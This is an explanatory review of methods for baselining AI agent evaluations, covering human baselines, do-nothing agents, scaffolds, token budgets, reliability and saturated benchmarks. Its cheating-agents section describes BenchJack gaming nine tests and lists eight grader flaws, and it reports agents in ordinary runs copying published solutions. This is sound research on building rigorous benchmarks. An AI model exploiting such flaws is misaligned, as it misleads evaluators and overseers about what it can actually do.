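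In November 2026, METR published comparisons between public models and people on work related to AI research. Kinniment and colleagues found that on coding and optimization tasks, the models usually match or beat the skilled people METR tested. In an optimization task, the agent must improve something that already works, for example by making it faster, and a program measures the improvement.

The result is a major change from RE-Bench, where experts overtook the agents after about eight hours. But it applies only to the people METR tested, who are not necessarily the best in the field. A public competition can provide a stronger human baseline, because many people build on one another's records over months. METR uses a restricted version of one such competition, the NanoGPT Speedrun, in which contestants try to train a small language model as quickly as possible. METR (2026) judged Claude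 Mythos 5.2 to be substantially better than Claude Fable 5.1 on tasks with checkable results, largely because Mythos 5.2 performed strongly on this task.

The models did much worse on tasks that require judgment. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes two of them. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI, and METR's researchers scored the designs and considered none of them useful. In the other, models scored philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

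The second task is probably LMCA (Language Model Conceptual Argumentation), which METR (2026) had already used to test Claude Mythos 5.1. *A dataset of rated conceptual arguments* (2026) describes the task, for which human experts rated 951 critiques of short texts on subjects such as ethics, decision theory and AI safety. They judged, among other things, whether a critique's claims were correct, how central the point it attacked was to the text and how successful the attack was.

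A model rates the same critiques, and its score is the correlation between its overall ratings and the experts' average, multiplied by 100. The experts don't fully agree with one another, so even an excellent judge could not reach 100. Four to six people independently rated about 50 of the arguments, and the benchmark's designers used these ratings to estimate that the highest realistic score is about 85, according to Epoch AI.

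The experts therefore provide both the baseline and the answer key. A model that judged arguments better than the experts would lose points wherever it rightly disagreed with them. LMCA can show that a model's judgment differs from the experts' by more than the experts differ among themselves, but not that the model judges arguments better than they do.

The failure at designing evaluations is harder to interpret because its significance depends on how demanding METR's researchers were. If they would also have rejected nine out of ten proposals from experienced colleagues, a complete failure by the models would be less striking. Still, other METR tests also suggest that models are weak at open-ended research. In June, METR (2026) ran Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, and the model solved some that no public model had solved before. But on a more open-ended research task,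 it made poor choices about which measures of success and which information to prioritize.

METR's *Progress Report* (2026) describes a similar divide in the abilities of agents that AI companies used internally in early 2026. When progress was easy to check, the agents completed software projects that would take human experts days or weeks. They were significantly weaker at strategic judgment and at anticipating what an adversary would do.

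One likely reason is that companies can train models most easily on tasks with checkable answers. Reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for success, is harder to use if success is vague or takes a long time to confirm. Newsroom America makes this point about choosing a research direction. On Anthropic's Alignment Science Blog, researchers similarly describe models as typically worse at tasks that nobody can verify by experiment or mathematics. Such tasks are also hard to test, so evaluators can compare agents and people most precisely on the work where agents are strongest. A collection of precise comparisons will therefore tend to make agents look better than they are at work in general.

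### What evaluators report about their baselines

Readers need to know how a human baseline was obtained to interpret it, but papers often don't say. Kang and colleagues reviewed the papers behind 101 vision benchmarks and found that only 49 included a human baseline. Of those, 28 didn't state how many people took part. One paper mentioned a time limit for its participants, and one gave the screen resolution. Kang and colleagues point out that the other studies may also have been careful but not reported these details.

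*STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting tests of dangerous chemical and biological capabilities. One problem it is meant to solve is that companies claim a model is "above human average" without defining how expert those humans were. The paper credits Wei and colleagues with raising this problem in 2025.

Under the standard, a company that uses a human baseline should describe:

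- who took part and how the company recruited them
- how well they did, and how their test differed from the one the model took
- how the company elicited their performance

McCaslin and colleagues developed a reporting standard with 23 experts from government, companies, universities and civil society. Under this standard, a company without a human baseline should explain why one would be inappropriate or infeasible, and offer another point of comparison. The standard covers only the quality of the reporting, so a company could follow it perfectly and still have used a poor baseline, but outsiders would at least be able to see that.

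Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025), in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, applied the standard to reports that three companies had published before it existed. Google DeepMind's report on Gemini 2.5 Pro compared the model only with earlier Gemini models, so readers could see that it had improved but not whether its scores were high. Reed and colleagues added human experts' scores from other publications. The model outscored the experts on three of the six tests and was plausibly within the margin of error on the other three.

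This addition makes the report much more informative, and possibly more alarming, but one of the comparisons used a harder format for people than for the model. In a test of troubleshooting virology experiments, the experts had to identify every correct answer to a question, while Gemini only had to pick one. The easier format can raise scores and hide differences between models. OpenAI's o1 and o3 both scored 59% on it, but on the harder format o1 scored 35% and o3 scored 44%.

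For vision tests, Kang and colleagues recommend giving people the same questions, answer options and scoring as the models, and letting them read the question first and view the image at their own pace. They don't regard the resulting score as the limit of human ability, since people might do better if they could zoom in.

### Reliability, context and work in teams

An agent can beat a human baseline on average and still be too unreliable to use. GPT-5.4's work was at least as good as the professional's in 83% of GDPval comparisons. If results were independent, ten pieces of work in a row would all meet this standard only about 16% of the time (0.83^10). A second professional would not always match the first one either, so how bad the failures are matters more. A win rate doesn't measure this, because a slightly clumsy layout and a dangerous error in a patient's care plan would each count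 as one loss.

Most of these experiments also remove an advantage that people have at work. GDPval provides a complete task description and the necessary files, and the model gets no feedback on a first draft. An employee might spend much of the time finding out what a client wants and revising the work after a conversation. In ARC-AGI-3, everyone starts with no knowledge of the game. This is fair to the agents but, as with METR's baseliners, it leaves out what long-serving staff know about their work.

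A contest between people and agents also doesn't show how well they work together. A mixed team can do better than either if its members make different mistakes. In Kang and colleagues' experiment, each model correctly answered between 32 and 71 of the 960 questions that a majority of people got wrong even with unlimited viewing time. A team gains from this only if someone can tell which answer is right, and checking an agent's work may take longer than doing the task without it. Evaluators therefore need separate trials in which people use agents. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot of this kind, in which people reached the same result about 1.8 times as fast with a newer model as with an older one.

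## Comparisons with trivial programs, earlier agents and larger budgets

An evaluator can set a baseline without human participants by running a program that does nothing or guesses at random, the same model in a simpler scaffold, or an earlier model under the same conditions. Unlike most human baselines, these runs are usually cheap enough to repeat whenever the test changes.

### The score for doing nothing

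A do-nothing agent ends every task without taking any action. If it passes a task, the grader is rewarding something other than work.

In the tau-bench test, an agent serves customers of an airline or a shop and has to follow the company's rules. Some customers ask for things that the rules forbid, such as a change to a non-refundable ticket. The agent should refuse, and the grader checks that the database is unchanged, but an agent that does nothing also meets this condition. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (Zhu, Jin and colleagues, 2025) reports that a do-nothing agent passes 38% of the airline tasks and 6% of the retail tasks. An agent that used OpenAI's GPT-4o had scored 35% on the airline tasks, lower than the do-nothing agent.

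Zhu and colleagues wrote a checklist for finding such problems. A test has task validity if all agents with the ability being tested, and no others, can complete its tasks. It has outcome validity if the grader passes a run exactly when the agent has completed the task. Of ten popular agent tests, seven had flaws in task validity, seven had flaws in outcome validity, and all ten had gaps in reporting.

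Flaws in a test can make scores too high or too low. On KernelBench, where agents write code for graphics chips, the share of correct programs was about 31 points too high because the grader tried too few kinds of input. In the browser section of OSWorld, a test of computer use, one leading agent's score was 28 points too low because websites had changed since the test came out and 13 of the 46 tasks no longer worked.

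Reference solutions can reveal tasks that wrongly fail everyone, which a do-nothing agent can't. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) reports both checks on a revised test of software repair. An empty submission failed all 642 tasks, and the reference solutions passed all of them. The grader might still accept a half-finished repair, or reject a correct one that differs from the reference.

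### Correcting a score for unearned success

Suppose a do-nothing agent passes a share b of the tasks. If a real agent passes all of those and a share k of the rest, its total score is

s = b + (1 − b)k

and therefore

k = (s − b) / (1 − b)

An agent that scores 60% on a test where doing nothing scores 38% would have completed only about 35% of the tasks that require some action, since (0.60 − 0.38) / (1 − 0.38) ≈ 0.35.

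The correction assumes that the agent passed every task that the do-nothing agent passes. On tau-bench this can be badly wrong, because an active agent may fail some of those tasks by granting a forbidden request. The formula gives the GPT-4o agent an impossible success rate of about −5%, so that agent must have failed some of them. If the agent that scored 60% passed half of the tasks that the do-nothing agent passes, its success rate on the remaining tasks would be 41 / 62, or 66%. If it passed none, the rate would be 97%. The 35% is therefore the lowest rate consistent with its score, not a best estimate.

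An evaluator who has results for each task doesn't need the formula and can report the two groups separately. This is better than discarding the tasks that need no action, since refusing a forbidden request is part of the job. But each group then has fewer tasks than the full test. For example, 31 of tau-bench's 50 airline tasks require some action.

The same formula corrects for guessing. On a test with four options per question, a random agent scores 25%, and a score of 60% is corrected to 47%. The correction assumes that an agent either knows the answer or guesses blindly. An agent that can rule out two options will guess correctly half the time, so the corrected score will overstate how many answers it knows.

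### Agents that try to cheat

An agent that does nothing shows only how many points require no effort. To find out how many points an agent could get by cheating, evaluators need an agent that tries to cheat. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026) built one called BenchJack in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*. It examines a test and looks for a way to get the highest possible score without doing the tasks, using only information and actions available to an ordinary agent.

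On nine of ten popular agent tests, including SWE-bench Verified and OSWorld, BenchJack achieved a near-perfect score without solving a single task. It reported 219 flaws, which Wang and colleagues sort into eight types:

- The agent and the grader share an environment.
- The agent has more permissions than it needs.
- The answers are within the agent's reach.
- The grader runs code or other input that the agent controls.
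- The grader trusts results that the agent can alter.
- The grader matches text too loosely.
- The scoring rules have gaps.
- The submission can influence a language model that acts as the judge.

The number of flaws in a test is a poor measure of how vulnerable it is. Most flaws affected either one task or the whole test, and a single flaw that affects the whole test is enough to make every score doubtful.

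After one round of repairs, almost none of the original attacks worked. But when Wang and colleagues ran BenchJack again, it found new attacks, and the share of vulnerable tasks had fallen by more than half on only four tests. Further rounds reduced the share to under 10% on those four, and to zero on two of them. The other tests had flaws in their basic design, such as a grader that ran in the same process as the agent.

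BenchJack shows that cheating is possible, but not that published scores come from it. Establishing that requires checking what agents did in ordinary runs. Shao and colleagues had a language model review the records of 2,385 runs from a range of agent tests, looking for information or control that the agent shouldn't have had and checking whether this had affected the score. The share of runs with such a problem ranged from zero on five tests to 67% on Frontier Science, a set of research questions. On Frontier Science, agents mostly found the source paper and copied its solution.

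These rates are not estimates for agent tests in general, because the researchers had preselected suspicious runs for five of the tests. Four of the five tests with no problems were also internal ones, whose solutions are probably harder to find online. The reviewing model makes mistakes too. In 53 Frontier Science runs that people had labeled, it missed 9 of the 38 with real problems and wrongly flagged 2 others.

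In five cases, Shao and colleagues could compare the inflated score with a score obtained without the shortcut. The scores differed by 0.45 to 1.00 on a scale from 0 to 1. The largest difference came from a grader that gave full credit to an empty submission. Running a do-nothing baseline before the test was released would have revealed this error.

### What an elaborate scaffold adds

A simple scaffold, such as a loop of thinking and acting, is the natural baseline for an elaborate one. If the same model scores equally well with the simple scaffold, the added components aren't improving its score.

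METR's *Measuring time horizon using Claude Code and Codex* (2026) compares METR's scaffolds with the coding products of Anthropic and OpenAI. METR repeatedly resampled its results to see how often each scaffold did better. With Claude Opus 4.5, Claude Code beat a simple loop in 50.7% of the samples. With GPT-5, Codex beat METR's Triframe, which generates several possible actions and picks the best, in only 14.5%. Neither difference was statistically significant. The products may have shown no clear advantage because companies build them for users who check in on the work, while METR's agents work alone. GPT-5 in Codex often ended a run by offering further help, although there was no user to respond.

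Dan and colleagues ran three models with downloadable weights in three scaffolds each. The gap in success rate between the best and worst scaffold was 0.9 points for GLM-5.3, 1.7 for Kimi K3 and 7.5 for Inkling. The scaffold had a larger effect on token use. Kimi K3 used 1.3 million tokens per solved task in one scaffold and 2.6 million in another, though its success rates in the two were only 1.5 points apart. *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents* (2026) reports that, across 300 runs, the number of tokens per solved task differed by a factor of 40 between scaffolds, while success rates differed by at most 8 points. That study used only 50 tasks, so it could easily have missed moderate differences in success.

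In Dan and colleagues' data, the choice of task explains 32% of the variation between success and failure, the model 2.7% and the scaffold 0.3%. Most of the rest is variation between runs. The model's share is small partly because all three models solved at least 84% of the tasks, which left little room for them to differ.

Scaffolds matter much more in other tests. Starace's comparison on GAIA found gaps of up to 28 points, and *Mingbird* (2026) cites a study of 66 configurations in which the ranking of models reversed between scaffolds. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026), a survey of agent systems, finds that a scaffold's complexity does not predict its effectiveness. In the coding results it collects, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score ranged from 33.6% to 53.6% depending on the scaffold, while scores for Claude Opus 4 and 4.5 ranged only from 73.2% to 77.6%. Newer models may need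 less help from a scaffold, though the survey covers fewer scaffolds for them.

### Earlier models as a baseline

To measure progress over time, evaluators can rerun an earlier model in the same scaffold as the new one. In the survey's example, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 52.8% and Claude Opus 4.5 scored 76.8% in mini-SWE-agent, a deliberately minimal scaffold, so none of the gain of 24 percentage points came from a better scaffold.

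Comparing published scores from different scaffolds can overstate the progress between models. Opus's highest score is 44 points above Claude 3.5 Sonnet's lowest, but a change of scaffold alone raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score by 20 points, so nearly half of the difference might come from the scaffold.

Evaluators also need to record the exact version of a baseline model, because the model's name doesn't identify the version. When AISI tested a later version of Claude Mythos Preview on its cyber ranges, that version completed The Last Ones in 6 of 10 attempts, compared with 3 of 10 for the earlier one. It was also the first model to complete another range, Cooling Tower. Chance could explain the difference on The Last Ones, but AISI warns that its estimates can change noticeably between versions of the same model.

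### How the token budget changes the score

Evaluators have to stop a run at some point, usually after a set number of tokens. For a long time the limit made little difference, because agents tended to get stuck well before reaching it.

AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* describes experiments with much larger budgets, which AISI ran with the security company Irregular. AISI allowed up to 50 million tokens per attempt and gave the agents a tool that condensed their history so they could keep working. All models did better with more tokens, but those from November 2025 gained more than older ones. Raising the budget from 10 million to 50 million tokens let the agents solve an additional 8% or so of AISI's tasks.

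The success rate rose roughly with the logarithm of the budget, so each doubling added about the same number of points. In AISI's example, a model that succeeds 5% of the time with 2 million tokens might reach 30% with 50 million. The budget doubles about 4.6 times over that range, adding about 5.4 points each time. If this pattern continued, another 5.4 points would require 100 million tokens, and a 50% success rate would require about 650 million.

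The average run at the 50-million limit cost around $10, and none cost more than $60. The expense comes from the number of runs, since five attempts at each of 100 tasks would cost about $5,000 per model.

Irregular suggests choosing a budget by looking at the cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. Suppose runs that cost $1 on average succeed 2% of the time, runs that cost $4 succeed 20% of the time, and runs that cost $16 succeed 25% of the time. The cost per success is then $50, $20 and $64. It falls at first because short runs rarely succeed, then rises because the extra tokens mostly go to agents that have already made a fatal mistake. Dan and colleagues saw a related pattern in software repair, where the typical failed run contained 1.6 to 2 times as much model-written text as the typical successful one.

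The budget with the lowest cost per success may be too small to show everything a model can do. In this example, the $16 runs still solve more tasks than the $4 runs.

Larger budgets don't help on every test. METR raised the budget for Claude Opus 4.5 in Claude Code from 8 million to 32 million tokens, and its time horizon barely changed. A larger budget may help more in cyber exercises because an agent can try one attack after another and usually knows when it has found the flag, whereas an agent that has misunderstood a software task may finish early with a wrong solution. The two experiments also used different models and scaffolds, which may explain part of the difference.

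Evaluators can check whether a token limit is too low without rerunning the test at several limits. METR plots the score at each number of tokens, counting runs that had not finished by then as failures. If the curve is still rising at the limit, the agent might have scored higher with more tokens. The scores for smaller budgets are only approximate, because METR's agents could see how many tokens they had left and might have used them differently under a tighter limit.

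### Fixed budgets and best effort

One policy is to give every model the same token limit and the same plain scaffold. AISI does this for its cyber time horizons, with a cap of 2.5 million tokens. The results are comparable from year to year and measure what a model can do with a modest amount of computing. AISI acknowledges that they understate the newest models' capabilities.

The cap also keeps AISI's test useful for longer, because a lower budget makes the same tasks harder. Without the cap, success rates are so high that AISI can't calculate time horizons. But a horizon measured with a cap applies only to that budget. For example, AISI estimates that with 2.5 million tokens, Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time at tasks that take an expert 16 minutes.

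A fixed token budget can understate how fast models are improving. Suppose an old model scores 20% with a small budget and 25% with a large one, while a new model scores 50% and 75%. The gain is 30 points with the small budget and 50 with the large one. AISI found that recent models benefit more from extra tokens than older models do, so its trend at 2.5 million tokens is probably slower than the trend with a larger budget.

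The other policy is best effort, in which evaluators seek the highest score they can get from each model by improving the scaffold and raising the budget until it no longer helps. This is the better guide to what a determined user could do with a model, which matters most when the test concerns a dangerous ability. The result is still only a lower bound. AISI used up to 100 million tokens on its cyber ranges, and it thinks performance would probably have kept improving with more.

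Best-effort scores from different years are hard to compare because evaluators also get better at testing. Starace cites a 2025 forecasting study in which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 33% on SWE-bench Verified with little effort from evaluators and 62.2% with a lot. A new model that scored 62% today would look like a large advance if compared with the first score, but not with the second. To separate progress in models from progress in testing, evaluators would have to retest the old model with today's scaffold and budget.

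Most published research is far from a best effort because it doesn't test the strongest models available. According to Starace, an audit of 4,766 papers by Gringras and Salahshoor found that the median paper tested models 10.85 points behind the frontier on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the time of evaluation. That is about nine months of progress at the recent pace of 14 points a year.

### Succeeding once and succeeding every time

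Evaluators can use a larger budget for many attempts at the same task instead of one long run. They can then measure pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds, and pass^k, the chance that all k succeed.

Suppose an agent passes 3 of 10 runs at a task. One can choose two of the ten runs in 45 ways. In 21 of these pairs both runs failed, so at least one succeeded in the other 24, and pass@2 is 24 / 45, or 53%. In only 3 pairs did both runs succeed, so pass^2 is 7%. *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability* (2026) gives the general formula for c successes in N runs:

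pass@k = 1 − C(N − c, k) / C(N, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items from n. If the agent never succeeded, the formula gives zero for every k, even though an eleventh run might have worked.

*ReliabilityBench* (2026) warns that raising the overall success rate to the power k gives pass^k only if the runs are independent. This calculation also fails when an agent always passes some tasks and always fails others, as GPT-5 did with METR's tasks of about two hours.

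Li, Ko and colleagues (2026) measured pass^k directly in *One Success Isn't Reliability*. They ran each model 20 times on each of 507 customer-service and office-support tasks, such as refunding an order or granting an employee access to an application. Claude Opus 5 succeeded in 66.5% of its runs and passed 47.5% of the tasks all 20 times, so most of its successes came from tasks it passed every time. If it had had the same 66.5% chance on every task, it would have passed only about 0.03% of them all 20 times.

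Qwen3.8-27B, a much smaller model with downloadable weights, succeeded in 51.7% of its runs. It passed 89.4% of the tasks at least once but only 10.9% every time. On the tasks it passed only sometimes, nearly four-fifths of the total, it succeeded about half the time. Opus 5's success rate on single runs was 15 points higher, but it always passed more than four times as many tasks. The test itself may cause some of the inconsistency, since a language model plays the customer and can respond differently each time.

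A high pass@k shows that a model can find a solution, which makes it a promising candidate for training. Li and colleagues trained Qwen3.8-27B with rewards from their own graders, and its single-run success rate rose to 60.8%. But pass@k doesn't predict or limit how much a model will improve.

In *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) examined whether agents have become more consistent over time. They ran 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 five times on each task in GAIA and on each of 26 airline tasks from tau-bench. They left out the other 24 airline tasks because an earlier study had found errors in them. Accuracy rose much faster than their overall measure of reliability, which improved only slightly.

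This doesn't mean that newer agents fail as often as older ones. Part of the reliability measure is the consistency of outcomes, which for a task with success rate p is

(2p − 1)^2

The consistency score is 1 if the agent always passes or always fails, and 0 if it passes half the time. An agent that passes 90% of its runs scores 0.64, as does one that passes 10%. The score is designed not to reflect how often the agent succeeds, so an agent that always fails counts as perfectly consistent. By this measure, whether an agent will pass a given task has not become much easier to predict from an earlier attempt.

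Rabanser and colleagues also varied the test conditions. Most models handled tool errors and changes in data format well, but many did worse when the researchers merely rephrased the instructions. The study used only one scaffold per test, and other scaffolds might give different results.

Many papers have no data on consistency because their runs weren't repeated. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) notes that published scores too often come from a single run per task, and that papers rarely state the number of runs.

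## Studies of tests that reached their ceiling

Once a test reaches its ceiling, its designers must replace it, extend it or stop comparing the best agents. Some tests take much longer than others to reach their ceiling, and researchers have begun to study why.

### How many tests are saturated

In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (2026), Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues examined 60 text-based tests of language models, including a few agent tests. They call a test saturated if the top models' scores are too close to tell apart and near the highest the test allows. If the scores are close together but low, the test has only stagnated, and a better kind of model may make it useful again. The definition does not depend on human performance, because models that beat people can still differ from one another.

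To measure saturation, they compare the best score on a test, s1, with the fifth best, s5:

R = (s1 − s5) / SE

S = e^(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the difference between the two scores. The index S is close to 1 when the gap between the scores is small compared with SE, and close to 0 when the gap is large. Akhtar and colleagues count a test as highly saturated if S is at least 0.7, and 29 of the 60 tests met this threshold.

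That share depends heavily on how Akhtar and colleagues calculate the standard error. Suppose a test has 400 questions and the top five models score between 85% and 90%. The usual standard error of the difference between first and fifth place is 2.3 points, which gives an index of 0.01, so the test still separates the two. But Akhtar and colleagues replace the number of questions with its square root, here 20, so that a few enormous tests don't distort the comparison. This raises the standard error to 10.4 points and the index to 0.79. When they used the full number of questions instead, only 18% of the tests stayed in the same saturation band, out of five, though the tests' order changed little. The study is therefore more reliable for ranking tests by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

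The index also doesn't distinguish scores near the maximum from scores near zero, because it uses the best observed score as the ceiling. Five models that scored between 2% and 5% on the same test would produce an index of 0.76.

### Which design features make a difference

A test's age and size had the most consistent effects on saturation. About 43% of the tests released in the previous two years were highly saturated, compared with 55% of those more than five years old. That difference alone could be due to chance, but age still mattered when Akhtar and colleagues analyzed all the features together. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the index uses the number of questions to calculate the standard error, though larger tests do measure small differences better.

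Tests put together by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Experts may simply have chosen harder questions, and the analysis doesn't account for how hard each test was at release. Several other features made no clear difference:

| Feature | Tests with and without it | Finding |
|---|---|---|
| Private questions | 4 and 56 | No clear difference |
| Open-ended answers instead of a fixed choice | 31 and 28 | No clear difference |
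| Questions built from templates | 14 and 46 | No clear difference |
| More than one language | 16 and 44 | Less saturated, but also 16 months younger on average |

Four private tests are too few to rule out a benefit from secrecy. But secrecy only prevents models from memorizing the answers, and a test will still reach its ceiling when models learn to solve the problems. Akhtar and colleagues point out that this can be good news, because saturation of a valid test means that models have mastered the task.

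### FrontierMath Tier 4

FrontierMath is Epoch AI's collection of hard math problems, sorted into four tiers. Tier 4, the hardest, contains research-level problems. *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (henry, 2026), an article from the Chinese outlet QbitAI, reports that the best model scored about 5% when the tier came out in July 2025. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.

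The revision may have raised scores by fixing faulty problems, but it can't explain most of a 93-point gain unless nearly all the original problems were faulty.

In log-odds, the best score rose from −2.9 to 3.7 in 14 months. If it rose steadily, it spent only about nine months in the informative range between 10% and 90%. If each problem was attempted once, GPT-6 Astra's score of 97.6% would correspond to 40 of 41 problems or 41 of 42, so the next model could improve on it by only one problem.

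### METR's 16-hour limit

The usefulness of METR's suite declined more gradually because its tasks range from one second to 30 hours. In March 2026, after correcting its curve fitting, METR estimated the 50% horizon of Claude Opus 4.6 at about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra reports that the suite had 19 tasks longer than eight hours. Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably.

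In May, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its time horizons page and noted that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In June, METR could not set an upper limit on the abilities of Claude Mythos 5 even with its hardest software tasks, and said it would need more hard tasks to do so through testing alone.

As models approached the suite's ceiling, the intervals widened mainly on the upper side. The last two columns of this table show how far each end of the interval is from the estimate.

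| Model and suite | 50% horizon | 95% interval | Below | Above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, January 2026 | 60 minutes | 32 to 106 minutes | 1.9-fold | 1.8-fold |
| GPT-5, January 2026 | 214 minutes | 117 to 480 minutes | 1.8-fold | 2.2-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.5, March 2025 | 289 minutes | 110 to 1,268 minutes | 2.6-fold | 4.4-fold |
| Claude Opus 4.5, January 2026 | 320 minutes | 170 to 729 minutes | 1.9-fold | 2.3-fold |
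| Claude Opus 4.6, January 2026 | 12 hours | 5.3 to 66 hours | 2.3-fold | 5.5-fold |

An invented example shows why. Suppose an agent passes 90% of one-hour tasks, and the only longer tasks are ten that take people 16 hours. A logistic curve through the two success rates gives these horizons:

| 16-hour tasks passed | 50% horizon |
|---|---|
| 3 of 10 | 7.4 hours |
| 4 of 10 | 10 hours |
| 5 of 10 | 16 hours |
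| 6 of 10 | 30 hours |
| 7 of 10 | 91 hours |

If the agent passes three of the ten instead of five, the horizon is divided by 2.2, while if it passes seven, the horizon is multiplied by 5.7. More failures make the curve steeper, and it crosses 50% between one and 16 hours, where there are tasks on both sides of the crossing. More successes make the curve shallower, so it crosses 50% far beyond the longest task. At nine passes, the curve is level and never reaches 50%.

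METR calculates its intervals by resampling the tasks. Some samples include mostly long tasks that the model can solve, and these produce the very long horizons at the top of the interval. As METR notes, the suite has no tasks longer than 30 hours, so the data barely constrain such long horizons. The lower limit of 5.3 hours for Opus 4.6 is therefore much better supported than the upper limit of 66 hours.

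### Starting near zero success

One way to make a test last is to choose tasks that current models can't do. Kwa writes in his METR note on the limits of time horizons that METR mostly makes tasks that models may be able to do in one or two years. Epoch AI used a stricter criterion for the test described in Burnham's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős*. The test consists of 68 problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all unsolved in August 2026. An AI system has to prove or disprove each statement within a fixed budget.

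The problems are written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check proofs, so grading doesn't require an answer key. A separate human baseline is also unnecessary, because nobody had solved any of the problems when Epoch AI chose them.

However, such a test may provide little information for a long time. A model that solves none of the 68 problems could still have a true success rate of up to about 4%, and two models that score zero can't be ranked. Some problems may also stay unsolved for decades, so scores could level off far below 100%.

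Choosing tasks because certain models fail them also makes those models look worse than they are. Suppose models A and B each solve half of a large pool of tasks, and their successes are independent. If the designer keeps only the tasks that A failed, A will score 0% and B 50%, though they are equally capable. A designer can reduce this bias by choosing tasks that several models fail, or by judging difficulty without using any model's results.

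### Adding a harder level

Designers can also keep the old tasks and add harder ones. METR did this in January 2026, more than doubling the number of tasks of eight hours or longer. This reduced the upper end of the interval for Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the estimate to 2.3 times. But by February, the larger suite was also nearly saturated, according to METR (2026).

Longer tasks cost more to build and to time people on. Kwa calls both steps "super expensive" and says his team did the least work it could to get a sufficiently robust result. If horizons double every 3.6 months, the best model's horizon will catch up with a suite's longest tasks in about seven months, even if those tasks are four times as long as its horizon now. Each replacement for those tasks would have to be longer, so the hours needed to time people on a fixed number of tasks would also double every 3.6 months. METR has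 limited this work by estimating the lengths of most long tasks instead of timing people on them.

### Scoring how good a result is

A test can measure how good a result is instead of setting a pass mark. One example is the Budget NanoGPT Speedrun, METR's version of the public competition in fast model training. An agent that matches the best known result can still improve on it, so the score has no fixed maximum.

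Akhtar and colleagues found that open-ended tests were no more durable than multiple-choice ones. By "open-ended" they meant questions that a model answers in its own words but a grader can still mark right or wrong, so their result is weak evidence about tasks scored by how good the outcome is.

The scores are hard to interpret as amounts of ability. Cutting a training time from 40 minutes to 30 and cutting it from 4 to 3 are both 25% improvements, but the second may be much harder because contestants have already found the easy speedups. The scores also don't include a success rate, so METR can't simply add them to its time-horizon data. Because the competition is public, a newer model may have seen better solutions in training than an older one.

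A single task is also narrow evidence, although METR based its judgment of Claude Mythos 5.2 mainly on the Speedrun and information from Anthropic. A model that is unusually good at optimizing training code would do well on the Speedrun without being better at other work. More tasks of this kind would help, but each would need its own scale. Tasks like METR's Sunlight, in which an agent does open-ended research and writes a report, would also need human judges.

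An evaluator with few tests of its own may depend more on the company that built the model. For its September assessment of Claude Mythos 5.1, METR ran only a small number of tests and primarily used background on earlier models and information from Anthropic, including scores on 212 benchmarks. Anthropic could review and edit the summary, but METR approved the final text.

### Contests between agents

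In a contest between models, the opponents get stronger as new models enter. In *Agent Island* (Murphy, 2026), 49 language models played 999 games modeled on the television show *Survivor*. Each game has seven players with anonymized names. In each of five rounds, they talk privately, address the group and vote one player out. The remaining two make a final speech, and the eliminated players choose the winner.

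Murphy rates the models with a version of the Plackett-Luce model, which gives each player i a skill λi. The probability that player i wins a game is

P = λi / (sum of the skills of all seven players)

With two players, this is the Rasch model, P = u / (u + v), where v is the opponent's skill instead of a task's difficulty. GPT-5.5 came first with a skill of 5.64, and GPT-5.2 came second with 3.10. Against six players with a skill of 1 each, GPT-5.5 should win 5.64 / 11.64, or 48%, of its games. It actually won 68 of 152, or 45%. Seven equal players would win 14% each.

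Skill in this rating model is relative. If every λ were ten times as large, the predictions would be the same. If all the AI models improved equally at persuasion, their ratings wouldn't change. A contest can therefore show that one AI model beats another, but not that either can do a particular job. To track progress over time, the organizer has to keep some older, unchanged AI models in the pool.

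Murphy argues that the test is unlikely to saturate, because a new model can always overtake the leader. But the leader's margin can become hard to measure. In games against six opponents at once, each with a skill of 1, a model with a skill of 100 wins 94% of the time and one with a skill of 200 wins 97%. The two models would be difficult to tell apart unless they faced stronger opponents or often played each other.

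The ratings also assume that a player's skill doesn't depend on who else is playing, but Murphy found evidence against this. In the final vote, models were 8.3 percentage points more likely to support a finalist from their own company than other models were. The effect was 15.7 points for OpenAI's models and a statistically insignificant 3.7 for Anthropic's. Since the names were hidden, the models may have responded to a familiar style. This preference could have helped GPT-5.5 against other companies' models, but it probably doesn't explain GPT-5.5's lead over GPT-5.2, which is also from OpenAI.

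### Larger generated tasks

A program can easily generate new tasks and make them larger as agents improve, as WeightBench is designed to do. Akhtar and colleagues found little saturation in fully synthetic tests, but these tests are recent and may not have had time to saturate.

The finding about templates suggests that new versions of a problem aren't enough to keep agents from reaching a test's ceiling. Changing the numbers stops an agent from reusing a memorized answer, but an agent that has learned the general method will solve every version. Larger tasks raise the ceiling only if they require more skill, so designers should try several agents on tasks of increasing size before relying on size to make a test harder.

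### Keeping the trend when the tasks change

If designers replace a saturated test with a completely new one, they can't directly compare the new scores with earlier ones. Understanding AI gives the example of Humanity's Last Exam, which is clearly harder than the older test MMLU, though it's hard to say by how much.

A common unit such as human working time doesn't fully solve this. Suppose model A has a horizon of one hour on an old suite in January, and model B has a horizon of two hours on it in July. The evaluator then switches to a new suite, on which model C has a horizon of eight hours the following January. Progress seems to have sped up, from one doubling in six months to two. But if the evaluator also runs B on the new suite and gets four hours, C is only one doubling ahead of B, and the pace hasn't changed.

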